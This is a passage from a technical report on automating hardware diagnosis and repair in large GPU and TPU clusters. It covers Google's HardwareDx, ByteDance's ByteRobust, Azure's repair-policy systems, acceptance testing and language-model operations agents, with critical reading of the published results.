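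In the example, the "missing" signals pass from the two GPUs to their neighbours. If the GPUs share a chain, both signals reach the same PCIe parts, which suggests that those parts are faulty. If the GPUs are on separate chains, each chain receives only one signal. Google deliberately withholds each part's address within the machine, so the model can't learn a pattern specific to GPUs 2 and 3. It can only learn a pattern about two GPUs on one chain, which applies to every identical chain.

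Each round of message passing carries information across one link, but some of Google's failure patterns span eight links. The model therefore alternates these rounds with Transformer layers, which can pass information directly between any two points. These layers also connect the "software" point to the rest, since it has no physical connection to the hardware.

For machines with several missing GPUs, HardwareDx recommended PCIe repairs in 76.3% of cases, GPU repairs in 8.5%, backplane repairs in 6.8% and software remedies in 8.5%. These figures leave out the 9.7% of cases with additional symptoms. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the recommendations were right.

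The engineers tested which parts of the model matter by removing them, using data from a recent TPU, Google's own AI chip. The full model had an F1 score of 0.990. With message-passing layers alone it scored 0.985, and with Transformer layers alone 0.929. Decision trees, which received the signals without the wiring, scored 0.540. The wiring clearly helps, but adding Transformer layers to message passing improves the score only slightly.

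Removing the language model's vectors cut the score to 0.444, but this doesn't show that a language model is essential. The names of the failed tests are text, so without those vectors the diagnostic model could hardly distinguish one failed test from another. In a separate experiment on the same chip, removing the failed tests altogether had a similar effect, cutting the score from 0.972 to 0.353. Wen and colleagues don't report a fairer comparison, which would replace the language model with a lookup table.

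On the H100, a model that received only the results of the diagnostic tests did as well as one that received all 13 types of signal. Engineers still write those tests by hand, but HardwareDx replaces the rules that interpret the results. It also cuts the time needed to define about 400 symptoms for a new platform from two months of an engineer's work to one.

### Three predictions and how the model learns them

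HardwareDx makes three predictions for each machine: whether each part is faulty, what technicians would do to it, and whether the machine would pass its next test if they did. It learns to make each prediction by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.

For the fault prediction, experts go through old cases and mark the faulty parts. Let $C$ be the number of parts. For part $c$, let $f_c$ be 1 if the experts marked it and 0 if they didn't, and let $p_c$ be the predicted probability that it is faulty. The loss is

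$$L_{\text{fault}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\big[f_c \log p_c + (1-f_c)\log(1-p_c)\big]$$

A faulty part adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being faulty, but 2.3 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the sum sharply.

The other two predictions use records of past repairs, so they need no expert labels. Each record is a series of failed tests and repair actions that ends when the machine passes. There were about 81,000 such records for H100 machines alone, compared with 6,780 expert-labelled cases.

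To predict what technicians would do, the model considers every action $a$ on every part. Let $A_{ca}$ be 1 if they took that action and 0 otherwise, and let $q_{ca}$ be the predicted probability, or propensity:

$$L_{\text{habit}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c,a}\big[A_{ca} \log q_{ca} + (1-A_{ca})\log(1-q_{ca})\big]$$

For the success prediction, let $y$ be 1 if the machine passed the next test and 0 if it failed. Every part has exactly one recorded action in each round, since "no action" counts as one. Let $s_c$ be the predicted chance of a pass given the action on part $c$:

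$$L_{\text{success}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\big[y \log s_c + (1-y)\log(1-s_c)\big]$$

The model minimises the sum of the three losses.

The success loss uses one $y$ for all the parts, a weakness that Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If a technician reseats a GPU and replaces a PCIe cable in the same round and the machine passes, both actions get full credit, although one may have been useless. The opposite error occurs when both parts are broken. If the technician replaces the cable first, the machine still fails because of the GPU, and the record counts the cable replacement as a failed repair.

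Passing a test doesn't prove that a server has been repaired, because some faults are intermittent. Pattabiraman and colleagues note that a server may appear fixed and return to service with its fault unrepaired. HardwareDx would then wrongly learn from the record of that repair attempt that the last action worked.

### Barring repairs that technicians rarely make

HardwareDx has two ways to turn its predictions into a repair. The main one uses only the fault prediction. It treats any part with a fault probability above 0.5 as faulty, and the technician follows the next step in the plan for that type of part. Facebook's separate thresholds seem more sensible in principle, because a needless motherboard swap costs far more than a needless reseat. However, Google's plans reduce this problem by starting with mild steps where possible.

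The other way lets the model choose actions directly, and it needs a safeguard. If an unusual action appears only twice in the records, and the machine happened to pass both times, its recorded success rate is 100%. Technicians also sometimes record the wrong action. A model that picked the action with the highest predicted success would tend to choose actions whose success rates are inflated by small samples or recording errors.

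Google therefore makes the choice for each part in three steps. If the machine is likely enough to pass without any work on the part, the model leaves it alone. Otherwise it discards every action whose propensity is below a threshold, meaning that technicians would rarely take it in such a situation. From the remaining actions, it picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a:\; q_{ca} \ge \tau} s_{ca}$$

where $\tau$ is the propensity threshold and $s_{ca}$ is the predicted chance of success. If no action remains, the model recommends none.

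Wen and colleagues want to avoid physical harm to the hardware, which could happen if, for example, a technician swaps high-voltage components that still have power. They also want to avoid needless work, poor workmanship and a loss of trust among the technicians.

But how often technicians do something is only a rough guide to whether it is safe. The filter allows unsafe actions if they are common, and it can block the correct repair for a new kind of fault because nobody has tried it before. The record of parts and actions also may not show how a technician does a swap, which determines whether the machine still has power. The filter is a reasonable extra check, but technicians still need ordinary electrical safety procedures.

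Google tested this second method only in simulation. The engineers took 941 past repairs, chosen to be more varied and difficult than usual, and checked whether the model would have recommended all the actions that came just before the machine passed. It did so in 63% of cases, compared with 56% for the existing system. But the measure doesn't penalise extra recommendations, so a model can score higher just by recommending more repairs.

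### The live trial

In the live trial, Google used only the fault prediction and the repair plans, so the results don't measure the effect of the propensity filter. The engineers randomly assigned machines to HardwareDx or to the rules. HardwareDx served half the machines on the H100 platform and 20% on a new TPU platform, and the rules served the rest. The analysis covers 225 repair windows for the H100 and 2,567 for the TPU, where a window is one stay in the repair loop.

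This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison of repair times, because other improvements in the data centre would affect both groups. The rules were also a strong baseline, with a larger engineering team behind them than HardwareDx had.

The table gives the reductions and their standard errors. The 95% intervals are calculated here as the reduction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

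| Measure | Platform | Reduction | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to repair | H100 | 18.3% | 7.6 | 3.4% to 33.2% |
| Mean time to repair | TPU | 16.1% | 2.6 | 11.0% to 21.2% |
| Repair time that decides delivery | H100 | 28.3% | 10.7 | 7.3% to 49.3% |
| Repair time that decides delivery | TPU | 25.1% | 2.5 | 20.2% to 30.0% |

The TPU result is firm, since a reduction of 16.1% is more than six standard errors from zero. Even the low end of the interval would be useful to an operator. The headline H100 figure of 18.3% is less reliable. It probably reflects a real improvement, but the size of that improvement is very uncertain. If HardwareDx made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 60 trials. These results therefore give no evidence that HardwareDx works better on GPUs than on TPUs.

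Even these intervals may be too narrow. Google randomised by machine but calculated the standard errors as $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the repair times and $n$ is the number of repair windows, which treats each window as independent. A machine that keeps failing contributes several windows, and these probably resemble one another, so the data contain less information than the formula assumes. The H100 interval would include zero if its standard error were 23% larger, whereas the TPU's standard error would have to more than triple.

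The delivery figures are for new clusters. Google's contracts require a certain share of a cluster's machines to work before handover, so the slower repairs determine the delivery date. The engineers calculated what percentile of repairs must be complete by then and compared repair times at that percentile. (최 describes the result as a shorter wait between the end of quality assurance and delivery, which is a different measure.) The reductions at that percentile are larger than those in the mean, which suggests that HardwareDx helps most with long and complicated cases.

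A 16% cut in repair time would keep about 26 more nodes, or some 200 GPUs, in service at any time in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 80 failures a day and an average repair time of two days. The two-day figure is illustrative, since Google publishes only percentages.

Automated coverage, the share of cases the system diagnosed itself, also rose from 83.1% to 93.9% on the H100 and from 72.9% to 82.8% on the TPU. If experts had to diagnose all the remaining cases, their workload fell by about 64% and 37%, respectively. Wen and colleagues give no error margins for these figures, and coverage doesn't measure whether the diagnoses were right.

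If the diagnosis service breaks down, the system falls back on hand-written rules, which Google therefore has to keep maintaining. This fallback does not cover a confident but wrong diagnosis by the model. In that case, technicians carry out the wrong repair, and an expert sees the machine only after too many failed rounds of repair.

### Accuracy per part and per case

Wen and colleagues report that HardwareDx classifies parts as faulty or healthy with precision and recall both over 95%. Whether the diagnosis of the whole machine is right matters more to an operator. Wen and colleagues call this job accuracy, where a "job" is one repair case, not a training job. They don't define the measure exactly, but it appears to count a case as correct only if every part is classified correctly.

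These results were much lower at first on NVIDIA's H200, a newer GPU than the H100. General availability is the date the hardware became available to customers.

| System | Model from | Job accuracy | Job recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | General availability | 0.596 | 0.722 |
| Earlier HardwareDx, no pretraining | General availability | 0.521 | 0.664 |
| HardwareDx | General availability | 0.722 | 0.776 |
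| Earlier HardwareDx, no pretraining | Four months later | 0.749 | 0.819 |
| HardwareDx | Four months later | 0.942 | 0.969 |

At general availability, HardwareDx got 28% of cases wrong, compared with 40% for the rules, and Google considered it ready for production. Four months later, its error rate was about 6%. There is no later figure for the rules because Google can't rerun them on old cases. The rules' figure in the table is based on their recommendations at the time of each repair. Those recommendations included later improvements to the rules, so the figure may slightly understate HardwareDx's lead at general availability.

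Scoring whole cases instead of individual parts explains only some of the gap between 95% and 72%. If each machine has one faulty part, a model with 95% recall finds it in 95% of cases. With 95% precision, it also produces about one false flag in every 20 cases. If these errors are independent, the whole diagnosis is right in about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, of cases. The remaining 18 points are presumably lost because the hardware is new. On the more familiar TPU v7x, the two scores were almost identical, with an F1 of 0.990 for parts and a job accuracy of 0.988.

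Faults in new hardware are difficult to diagnose because the model has seen few examples of them. After six months of work on the H200, engineers had observed only half as many distinct kinds of failure as on earlier platforms. Google therefore pretrains the model on data from H100 machines and then adapts it to the H200. Adapting it took a tenth of the data that a model trained from scratch needed for the same performance. The advantage shrinks as data accumulates. On the newer B200, with all the available data, pretraining raised job accuracy only from 0.979 to 0.985.

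A model can also score well above zero on job accuracy without finding any faulty parts. In one H100 experiment, a model that received only the PCIe error counts never flagged a faulty part correctly (an F1 score of zero), but its job accuracy was still 0.369. This is probably because the experts had marked no faulty part in about 37% of the cases, and a model that flags nothing gets those right. If the H200 cases are similar, an accuracy of 0.6 or 0.7 is less impressive than it looks.

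### How good the labels are

These accuracy figures measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong. For each case, an expert reads the full history and the repair guidelines for the failed tests, and selects the parts that technicians should work on. If a technician reseated three parts at once and the machine recovered, the expert has to guess which one mattered. Labelling a new platform takes many months, so Google wants to rely more on the repair records, despite the difficulty of working out which repair deserves credit.

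The choice of test cases probably makes the model look better than it is, too. The engineers also evaluate it on a "golden set" of recent repairs that experts have filtered to represent the most common failure patterns. A model can do well on common patterns and still fail on rare ones, which cause many of the long repairs that delay new clusters.

Wen and colleagues describe two failure patterns in detail, the missing GPUs and the faulty memory, and HardwareDx did better than the rules on both. They describe no case in which it identified the wrong part as faulty, so an operator can't tell what its typical mistakes look like or how much damage they do. Engineers also used the memory pattern the model revealed to adjust the rules, a change that affected 2.9% of all cases of slow PCIe connections on Google's AI machines.

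## Choosing a repair, sending a technician and returning the machine to service

A diagnosis usually leaves several possible repairs. If the suspect part is a GPU, the agent can reset it, restart the whole server, have a technician reseat the GPU or order a new one. The milder repairs are quick and do little harm, but they often fail. Operators therefore rank repairs from mildest to most drastic, start with the mildest one that might work and skip steps when the evidence is clear.

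### The ladder of repairs

| Action | What it costs | What it destroys | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire a memory page | A few kilobytes of memory | Nothing, if the data is still readable | Often, with a restart |
| Restart | Minutes | Work since the last checkpoint, and evidence held in memory | No |
| Power-cycle | Minutes | The same, plus the internal state of each device | No |
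| Reinstall the software | A full set-up of the node | Everything on the system disks, including logs | No |
| Replace the node in its job | A spare node and a restart of the job | Work since the last checkpoint | Yes, the node can come back |
| Reseat or swap a part | A visit, hours of tests and perhaps a part | Sometimes a connector or a healthy part | Mostly |
| Hand the node to the vendor | Often days without the node | The operator's access to the evidence | Rarely |

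Replacing a node doesn't repair it, so an agent usually combines replacement with one of the other actions. Replacement can also destroy more than the table shows. ByteDance saves its checkpoints in the memory and on the local disks of the training machines, so removing a machine also removes the checkpoints stored on it. Wan and colleagues therefore keep a second copy on a machine outside any group that their software might remove together.

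Trying the wrong repair first wastes time. Levy and colleagues describe a server in Microsoft's Azure cloud that crashed and took 17 virtual machines (VMs) offline. VMs are simulated computers that customers rent on shared servers. The control software took 22 minutes to declare the server unhealthy and another 37 to try a restart. It waited 15 minutes for the restart to succeed, then recreated the VMs on another server, 74 minutes after the crash. The later diagnosis pointed to a faulty disk, which a restart was unlikely to fix. But the failed restart accounted for only a fifth of the delay, and most of the rest was also waiting.

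### Repairing memory before it fails

Some of Lenovo's servers can carry out the mildest repairs on their own. The repair software runs on the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard. According to an October 2025 Lenovo guide, the controller reads memory errors over its own connection, without disturbing the operating system. The older method interrupted the main processor once errors passed a threshold. These interruptions slowed the workload, so engineers could not set the threshold low enough to catch faults early.

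The controller predicts faults with a set of simple rules, which Lenovo derived from a larger machine-learning model trained on its service records. If it expects a fault that the server can recover from, the firmware has several options:

- It can ask the operating system to retire the page, a small block of memory that usually holds four kilobytes.
- It can apply a "soft" repair, which replaces a failing row of memory cells with a spare row while the server keeps running. This lasts only until the memory loses power.
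- It can schedule a "hard" repair for the next restart, which makes the replacement permanent and uses up the spare row.
- On servers with Intel processors, it can also work around a larger faulty region.

Lenovo leaves prediction and repair off by default, and customers need a paid licence to turn them on. The guide gives no figures for how many failures the feature prevents or how often it retires healthy memory. False alarms matter much less at this level of repair, since wrongly retiring a page wastes almost no memory. Hard repairs need more care because spare rows are limited.

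The evidence on when to act is better. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Mitigation of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field*, Boixaderas, Vicente and colleagues (2024) trained a program to decide when a warning sign in memory justifies a protective action. The operator specifies only how much computing time the action takes and whether the job can restart from that point. In a replay of two years of logs from the MareNostrum supercomputer in Barcelona, rather than a live trial, the method cut lost computing time by 54% compared with doing nothing and came within 6% of a method with perfect foresight.

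### Removing suspects first at ByteDance

ByteDance uses a system called ByteRobust to remove suspect machines without a full diagnosis. If a signal clearly identifies one machine, such as an unreachable GPU or a failed disk, ByteRobust stops the job and removes the machine immediately. Network faults often clear up on their own, so it typically waits for a second alert within five minutes before acting on them.

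Many crashes don't point to a machine. Wan and colleagues then work through a fixed sequence:

1. Test the GPUs and the connections between them, and remove any machine that fails.
2. If every machine passes, restart the job on the same machines, in case the fault was temporary.
3. If the job crashes again, undo the latest changes to the training code.
4. If it still crashes, search for a faulty machine by rerunning a smaller version of the job on groups of machines.

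The last step needs only two rounds of reruns. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 sometimes miscalculates. The first round splits them into six groups of consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second round groups them by their remainder after division by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The method assumes that the fault reappears during the reruns and that only one machine has it. With two faulty machines, two groups could fail in each round and leave four suspects.

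In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, immediate removal resolved 33% of failures, a plain restart 23%, undoing code changes 9% and the group search 1%. Wan and colleagues don't explain how the remaining third ended. Restarting or undoing code changes therefore resolved almost a third of the failures without removing any machine.

When a job hangs without an error message, ByteRobust removes a whole group of machines. To choose the group, it collects a stack trace (a list of the functions in the middle of running) from each process. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same point, so ByteRobust looks for the machines that differ and finds the group they share. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, such a group may have eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty.

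Removing a whole group of machines when only one is faulty can waste less machine time than leaving the job stalled during diagnosis. If seven healthy machines spend three days in testing, the operator loses 504 machine-hours. A stalled job on 1,200 machines loses the same amount in 25 minutes, and ByteDance's engineers once took more than an hour and a half to diagnose a hang by hand. In two production jobs, which lasted three months and one month, ByteRobust resolved 24 hangs and slowdowns by removing groups. If each group had eight machines, it removed healthy machines roughly 150 times.

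The supply of spares is the weak point when an agent deliberately removes machines in groups, because a pool sized for independent failures is too small. ByteDance keeps enough standby machines to cover 99% of cases, based on the failure rate of individual machines and assuming they fail independently. For 1,024 machines, this gives four standbys, so removing a group of eight uses them all and leaves four replacements to prepare from scratch.

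The three-month job spent up to 97% of its time on useful training, but there was no comparison job without ByteRobust. Wan and colleagues compare its recovery times with conventional stress tests. Recovery from errors in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on GPUs, took 93 seconds on average instead of 518, and recovery from an unreachable GPU took 10 seconds instead of 120. The comparison is loose because the ByteRobust times run from locating the fault to restarting the job, while the stress-test times cover only the testing. Recovery still took 71 minutes on average when the training loss became "not a number".

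### Handing the repair to the cloud provider

Microsoft Research operated a cluster of up to 2,144 AI chips of a new type, rented from Azure. *SIGMA* (2025) describes how its platform automated every step from fault to replacement. When a node is faulty, the platform cordons it and restarts its job on healthy nodes. For a software fault, it follows a prepared plan, which may be as simple as a reboot. For an uncorrectable hardware fault, it opens an urgent ticket containing the diagnosis in Azure's repair system. Azure's software accepts the diagnosis without a manual check, takes the physical server out of use and moves the VM to a healthy one. The platform tests the new server before it lifts the cordon.

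Previously, an operator had to notice the failure and file a ticket, and then an Azure team had to verify the failure and withdraw the server. The new process replaces a faulty server without human involvement. People may still diagnose and repair the broken server, but the researchers no longer have to wait for them.

The team reports these results:

| Measure | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
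| Average time to resume a job | 2.52 hours | 0.16 hours |
| Hardware failures recovered without a person | 43% | 98% |
| Time to detect a faulty node | 26.8 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Time to validate its replacement | 28.8 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Share of chips available | 86% | 98% |

The two middle times add up to what the team calls node recycling time, which fell from 55.5 hours to 5.3, and to 5.0 in August. This measure is a theoretical best case that assumes a replacement server is always available. None of the improvement comes from repairing hardware faster. The paper's overview reports a fall from 116 hours to 12, perhaps because it includes the wait for a replacement, but the team doesn't explain the difference.

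The team's claimed 7.9-fold improvement in utilisation is a misleading measure of maintenance. The share of chips available rose only from 86% to 98%, a factor of about 1.1, so most of the increase must come from the cluster having been largely unused in March. The sample is also small, since July's automation rate of 97.83% matches 45 out of 46 failures. The hardware was new, so its drivers and firmware were probably improving over the same months. Job recovery time is the most convincing result because it fell from 2.52 to 0.37 hours in April, just as the automation started.

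### Learning which repair works

An agent can also learn from the outcomes of its own repairs. Microsoft's Narya, which Levy and colleagues described in 2020, did this for Azure servers that it expected to fail. For every such server, its predecessor blocked new VMs, moved existing ones where possible, waited seven days, then forced the remaining VMs off and sent the server for repair. The forced moves disrupted customers needlessly when the prediction was wrong, and a server with a badly failing disk couldn't wait a week.

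Narya instead chose among several prepared plans. One was the old sequence. Another blocked new VMs and restarted the host's operating system while keeping the existing VMs in memory. A third only steered new VMs away from the server, and a fourth did nothing, as a baseline. The engineers first compared such plans in randomised experiments. Each server with a given warning had an equal chance of each plan, and got the same plan again if the warning came back. The engineers counted VM interruptions, including those on the servers the VMs had moved to. Once one plan was significantly better, every server with that warning got it.

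In a two-way experiment, half the servers keep getting the worse plan until the result is clear. Narya's later version treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. The agent has to balance using the plan that looks best so far (exploitation) against trying the others in case one is better (exploration).

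Narya used a method called Thompson sampling. For each plan $a$, it keeps a probability distribution over the average number of interruptions $\theta_a$:

$$\theta_a \sim \text{Gamma}\Big(1+\sum_i c_i\,\sigma^{T-T_i},\; 1+\sum_i \sigma^{T-T_i}\Big)$$

The sums run over the plan's past uses, $c_i$ is the number of interruptions that followed use $i$, and $T-T_i$ is the time since that use. The factor $\sigma$, normally 0.99, gives older results less weight. For each new server, Narya draws a random value from every plan's distribution and picks the plan with the lowest value.

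Suppose that plan A has had 20 interruptions on ten servers and plan B has had two on two servers, all of them recent. The distributions are then Gamma(21, 11), with a mean of 1.9, and Gamma(3, 3), with a mean of 1.0. Plan B gets the lower draw about 90% of the time. Plan A still gets the other 10%, which is sensible because two servers are weak evidence. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the worse plan almost disappears. (Levy and colleagues write that $\sigma$ brings the weight of a result close to zero after three months. With a time step of one day it would still be 40%, so the step must be much shorter.)

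Narya has to monitor a server for 10 to 30 days to count its interruptions, so a plan that has become harmful can stay in use for weeks. The engineers excluded some plans for certain failures and set upper and lower limits on how often Narya could choose each of the others. They also required a minimum number of observations before Narya could use the bandit's choice, and capped the number of blocked servers in each cluster.

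In nine production experiments, Narya reduced VM interruptions by an average of 26% compared with the old fixed plan. The best possible choice would have reduced them by 35%, so Narya achieved about three quarters of the possible reduction. Even the best choice would have left almost two thirds of the interruptions, which limits what any policy could achieve with the same predictions and plans.

Exploration gives some customers a repair that the provider suspects is worse, which is an ethical and commercial problem. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by learning only from past records. When an Azure server stops responding, Deoxys chooses between rebooting it and redeploying its VMs on another server.

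The old policy tried a reboot first and redeployed only if the server still hadn't recovered. Redeployment was therefore used on harder cases, which makes it look worse in past records than it is. Deoxys corrects for this with double machine learning. One model predicts the downtime from what was known about the server, and another predicts which action the old policy would have taken. The system then compares the two models' errors. If redeployments that the second model did not predict led to less downtime than the first model predicted, redeployment probably helped. Deoxys also uses a causal forest, which lets the estimated benefit differ between kinds of server.

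Deoxys's estimates from past records are reliable only if those records contain everything that influenced the old choices, and if each action was sometimes tried on similar servers. Deoxys therefore has a fallback for when its estimate is uncertain. It also accepts slightly more downtime if that avoids using another server, and it switches from reboot to redeployment if the same server fails repeatedly within a short time.

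Zhang and colleagues report that, in production, average VM downtime was 53% lower than under the old policy and the interruption rate was 49.5% lower. In a simulator, downtime was just over 14% lower than with the best existing method. The gap between the two downtime figures suggests that much of the production gain came from replacing a crude policy that relied on long fixed waits, and that a simpler method would have achieved part of it too.

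Azure's current system, AFPD (Azure Failure Prediction & Detection), went into operation in 2024 and returned to live experiments. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, describes it as a successor to Narya. It adds a contextual bandit, which chooses each action based on the circumstances of the case. Microsoft claims AFPD has reduced reboots by more than 36%, but the announcement doesn't describe the comparison behind this figure.

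All three Azure systems benefit because a VM can usually move to another server with only a brief pause. Losing a node disrupts a large training job more, so a GPU cluster operator could reuse the learning method but not the results.

### Reseat or swap?

Physical repairs raise a similar choice, with the added cost of parts. For illustration, suppose the diagnosis points to one part, which takes 4.5 hours to reseat or 5 hours to swap, including tests. Reseating it fixes 60% of cases. The two times are close because tests take up most of both. The example leaves out cases that neither repair fixes.

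If the technician reseats first, 40% of cases also need the swap, so the average repair takes 4.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for swapping first. Reseating first saves a part in the other 60% of cases. At 20 dollars per node-hour, the extra 1.5 hours cost 30 dollars, so swapping first is cheaper only if the part costs less than 30 / 0.6 = 50 dollars. On these numbers, the technician should swap a cheap cable straight away but reseat a GPU first.

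In general, let $t_r$ and $t_s$ be the times for a reseat and a swap, $p$ the share of cases that a reseat fixes, and $v$ the value of an hour. The price at which the two strategies cost the same is

$$\frac{v\,(t_r - p\,t_s)}{p}$$

The answer depends heavily on the situation:

| Situation | Reseat first | Swap first | Swap first if the part costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.5 hours | 5 hours | $50 |
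| A reseat fixes only 30% | 8 hours | 5 hours | $200 |
| A reseat fixes 80% | 5.5 hours | 5 hours | $12.50 |
| No spare, so 1,000 nodes wait | 6.5 hours | 5 hours | $50,000 |
| The part takes 24 hours to arrive | 16.1 hours | 29 hours | Never |

In the fourth row, every hour costs 20,000 dollars, so swapping first makes sense even for expensive parts. In the last row, reseating first is both faster and cheaper. Ordering the part before the reseat is better still, because delivery then overlaps with the tests and the average falls to 14.3 hours.

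Labour costs favour swapping, because reseating first leads to 0.4 more visits per case. If a visit costs 60 dollars, the threshold in the first row rises from 50 to 90 dollars. Reuse also favours swapping, because if the operator can test the removed part and put it back in stock, a needless swap costs only the handling. Some reseats also last only long enough to pass the tests, so the true value of $p$ is probably lower than the value estimated from the repair records.

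A fixed repair plan, like those Wen and colleagues use with HardwareDx, can't adjust to these differences unless it accounts for the price of the part, the stock on site and the number of waiting nodes. The calculation is simple enough for an agent to do for every case.

### What the technician gets

An agent that can't touch the hardware acts through a work order. The order must at least identify the node, the part and its position, and the action to take. Naming the wrong node can be worse than a wrong diagnosis, because the technician may shut down a healthy node that is running a job.

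Ozturk and colleagues describe two ways AFPD prepares for a technician's visit. It attaches a fault code with details of the suspected problem, so the technician can start with a test to confirm it. It also has a spare part delivered in advance, so the part is ready when the node comes out of service. The 36% figure counts reboots, so it doesn't measure whether either step speeds up repairs.

The time lost to visits with the wrong part depends on how accurate the diagnosis is. Suppose the diagnosis is right 70% of the time and each new attempt is no better than the last. A case then takes 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 visits on average, which is 7.1 hours at 5 hours per visit. With 90% accuracy, it takes 1.1 visits and 5.6 hours. If every part has to come from a warehouse a day away, the averages rise to 41 and 32 hours. Better diagnosis and a larger stock of parts can therefore partly substitute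 for each other.

Automation also adds a safety problem, because an agent that controls power remotely may restart an unresponsive server while a technician is working inside it. A note in the work order doesn't prevent this. The technician needs to disconnect the power physically or apply a lock that the agent can't override. The lock should stay on until the work is complete, which also stops the agent from counting the offline server as a new failure.

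Liquid cooling makes repairs slower and riskier. In NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs in 18 nodes, coolant flows through the nodes, so removing one means disconnecting its coolant lines. A leak can damage other nodes in the rack. Repairing one node may therefore require the operator to drain jobs from its neighbours first, and the agent should account for that lost work when deciding whether to send a technician.

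Robots could in theory carry out the work order too. Tape libraries have used robotic arms for decades, but their cartridges and slots are all identical. A GPU server has screws, tightly packed cables and sometimes coolant lines, and its layout changes with every generation. The production systems described here still depend on people for physical repairs. Google and Azure send technicians, and Microsoft Research's platform passes broken servers to Azure. Their published results include no repairs by robots, so they don't support the claim that robots routinely repair GPU servers in late 2026, though they don't rule out trials elsewhere.

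### Proving that the machine works

A repaired node needs a test before it returns to service, and the test has to be hard enough that a broken node is unlikely to pass by luck. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure at Reflection, an AI company that trained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs in NVL72 racks. Small programs on every node run passive checks, and the scheduler cordons any node that fails one. A separate system then tries a reboot or a power cycle, or hands the node to the vendor. Before the node returns, it has to pass an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours that puts the GPUs, the processor and the network connections under load. Reflection runs the same test on new nodes.

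Reflection can wait because it uses only 16 of the 18 nodes in each rack for the main job. The other two run less important work until the main job needs them.

Such a long test is worthwhile because a failed job loses a lot of training time. The training run had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step, and training then needed another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before it regained its speed.

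The main job used 1,536 nodes, so 9.7 minutes of standstill wastes about 248 node-hours, while an acceptance test uses at most 2.5. Testing saves about as much time as it uses, or more, if at least one in every hundred nodes tested would otherwise have stopped the job and the test keeps it out. This estimate omits the slow return to full speed and the work lost since the last checkpoint, both of which strengthen the case for testing.

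*SIGMA* reports that many of its jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any training had begun, which suggested that some nodes had been faulty from the start. The system now tests every node before a job can use it.

Even a test of two and a half hours misses some faults. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find GPUs that sometimes calculated wrongly, and several days to find two defective machines among six they had removed after a hang. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of silent data corruption at ByteDance. A test can also cause a fault. The same tool once removed a setting there that locked the GPUs' clock frequency, which slowed training.

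Reflection's second safeguard uses each node's history, applying a two-strike rule to each health check to identify nodes that keep failing. This can catch an intermittent fault that disappears during testing. But because the rule counts strikes separately for each check, a node with a loose connection could fail a different check each time and never get a second strike. Counting all failures per node would catch such a node, but it would also penalise nodes that had two unrelated faults.

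Reflection reports that its training job's software recovered automatically from 89 of 99 failures during a later stage of training, though this doesn't measure how often broken nodes were repaired. Most of the failures affected the GPUs that were generating text for the training process, which Reflection could replace without restarting the whole job. Automatic recovery failed in two cases and was interrupted in seven. The records for the remaining case don't show whether a person stepped in. Operators also had to mark some nodes as unhealthy by hand because the automatic checks had not done so in time.

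## Language-model agents that investigate and repair

HardwareDx, ByteRobust and the Azure systems choose from repairs that engineers listed in advance. An agent built on a language model can also write its own commands, so it can tackle faults that its makers didn't foresee. However, its makers can't check every possible action before deploying it.

A language-model agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, called a harness. The harness sends the model a text containing the task, the alert and a description of each available tool. The model responds with a tool call, such as a search through a node's log. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text and sends the full text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a diagnosis, reports that the repair is finished or runs out of time.

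Suppose a training job slows down because a network adapter has failed and its traffic now goes through another GPU's adapter. An agent might first compare the traffic on all the adapters in the job and find one with twice the normal load. It would then hypothesise that a neighbouring adapter has failed and check that adapter's error counts. If they are high, the agent drains the node. A rule could make the same checks every time, but an engineer would have to write it first. The agent doesn't need such a rule, but it may form a different hypothesis on the next run, or act on a poor one.

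Most of an agent's work is reading information about the system. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested several agents on deliberately broken software systems. The agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before first attempting a repair.

### NVIDIA's operations agent

*How NVIDIA Uses AI Agents to Streamline AI Factory Operations* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes an agent of this kind, the AI Factory Operations Agent. "AI factory" is the company's name for a data centre that trains or runs AI models. The agent works on NVIDIA's internal production clusters, which contain three generations of GPU. Site reliability engineers, the staff who keep services running, ask it questions in a chat window.

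A central agent receives the question and calls on sub-agents that each specialise in one area: hardware, job recovery, cluster management, research, observability (metrics and logs) or Kubernetes, the software that runs and restarts programs across a cluster. This division keeps each sub-agent's instructions short and its tools few. But a slow job may have its cause in one layer and its symptoms in another, so the central agent is needed to combine evidence across layers. According to NVIDIA, this reveals causes that separate tools miss.

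The sub-agents reach the cluster through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to other software. Each MCP server offers a small set of approved tools. A tool might return one node's temperature readings, for example, without giving the agent a command line on that node. But the agents also share much broader tools, including web search and code execution. Approving a code-execution tool does little to restrict what the code will do, so the agent also needs a sandbox, an environment that restricts the programs inside it.

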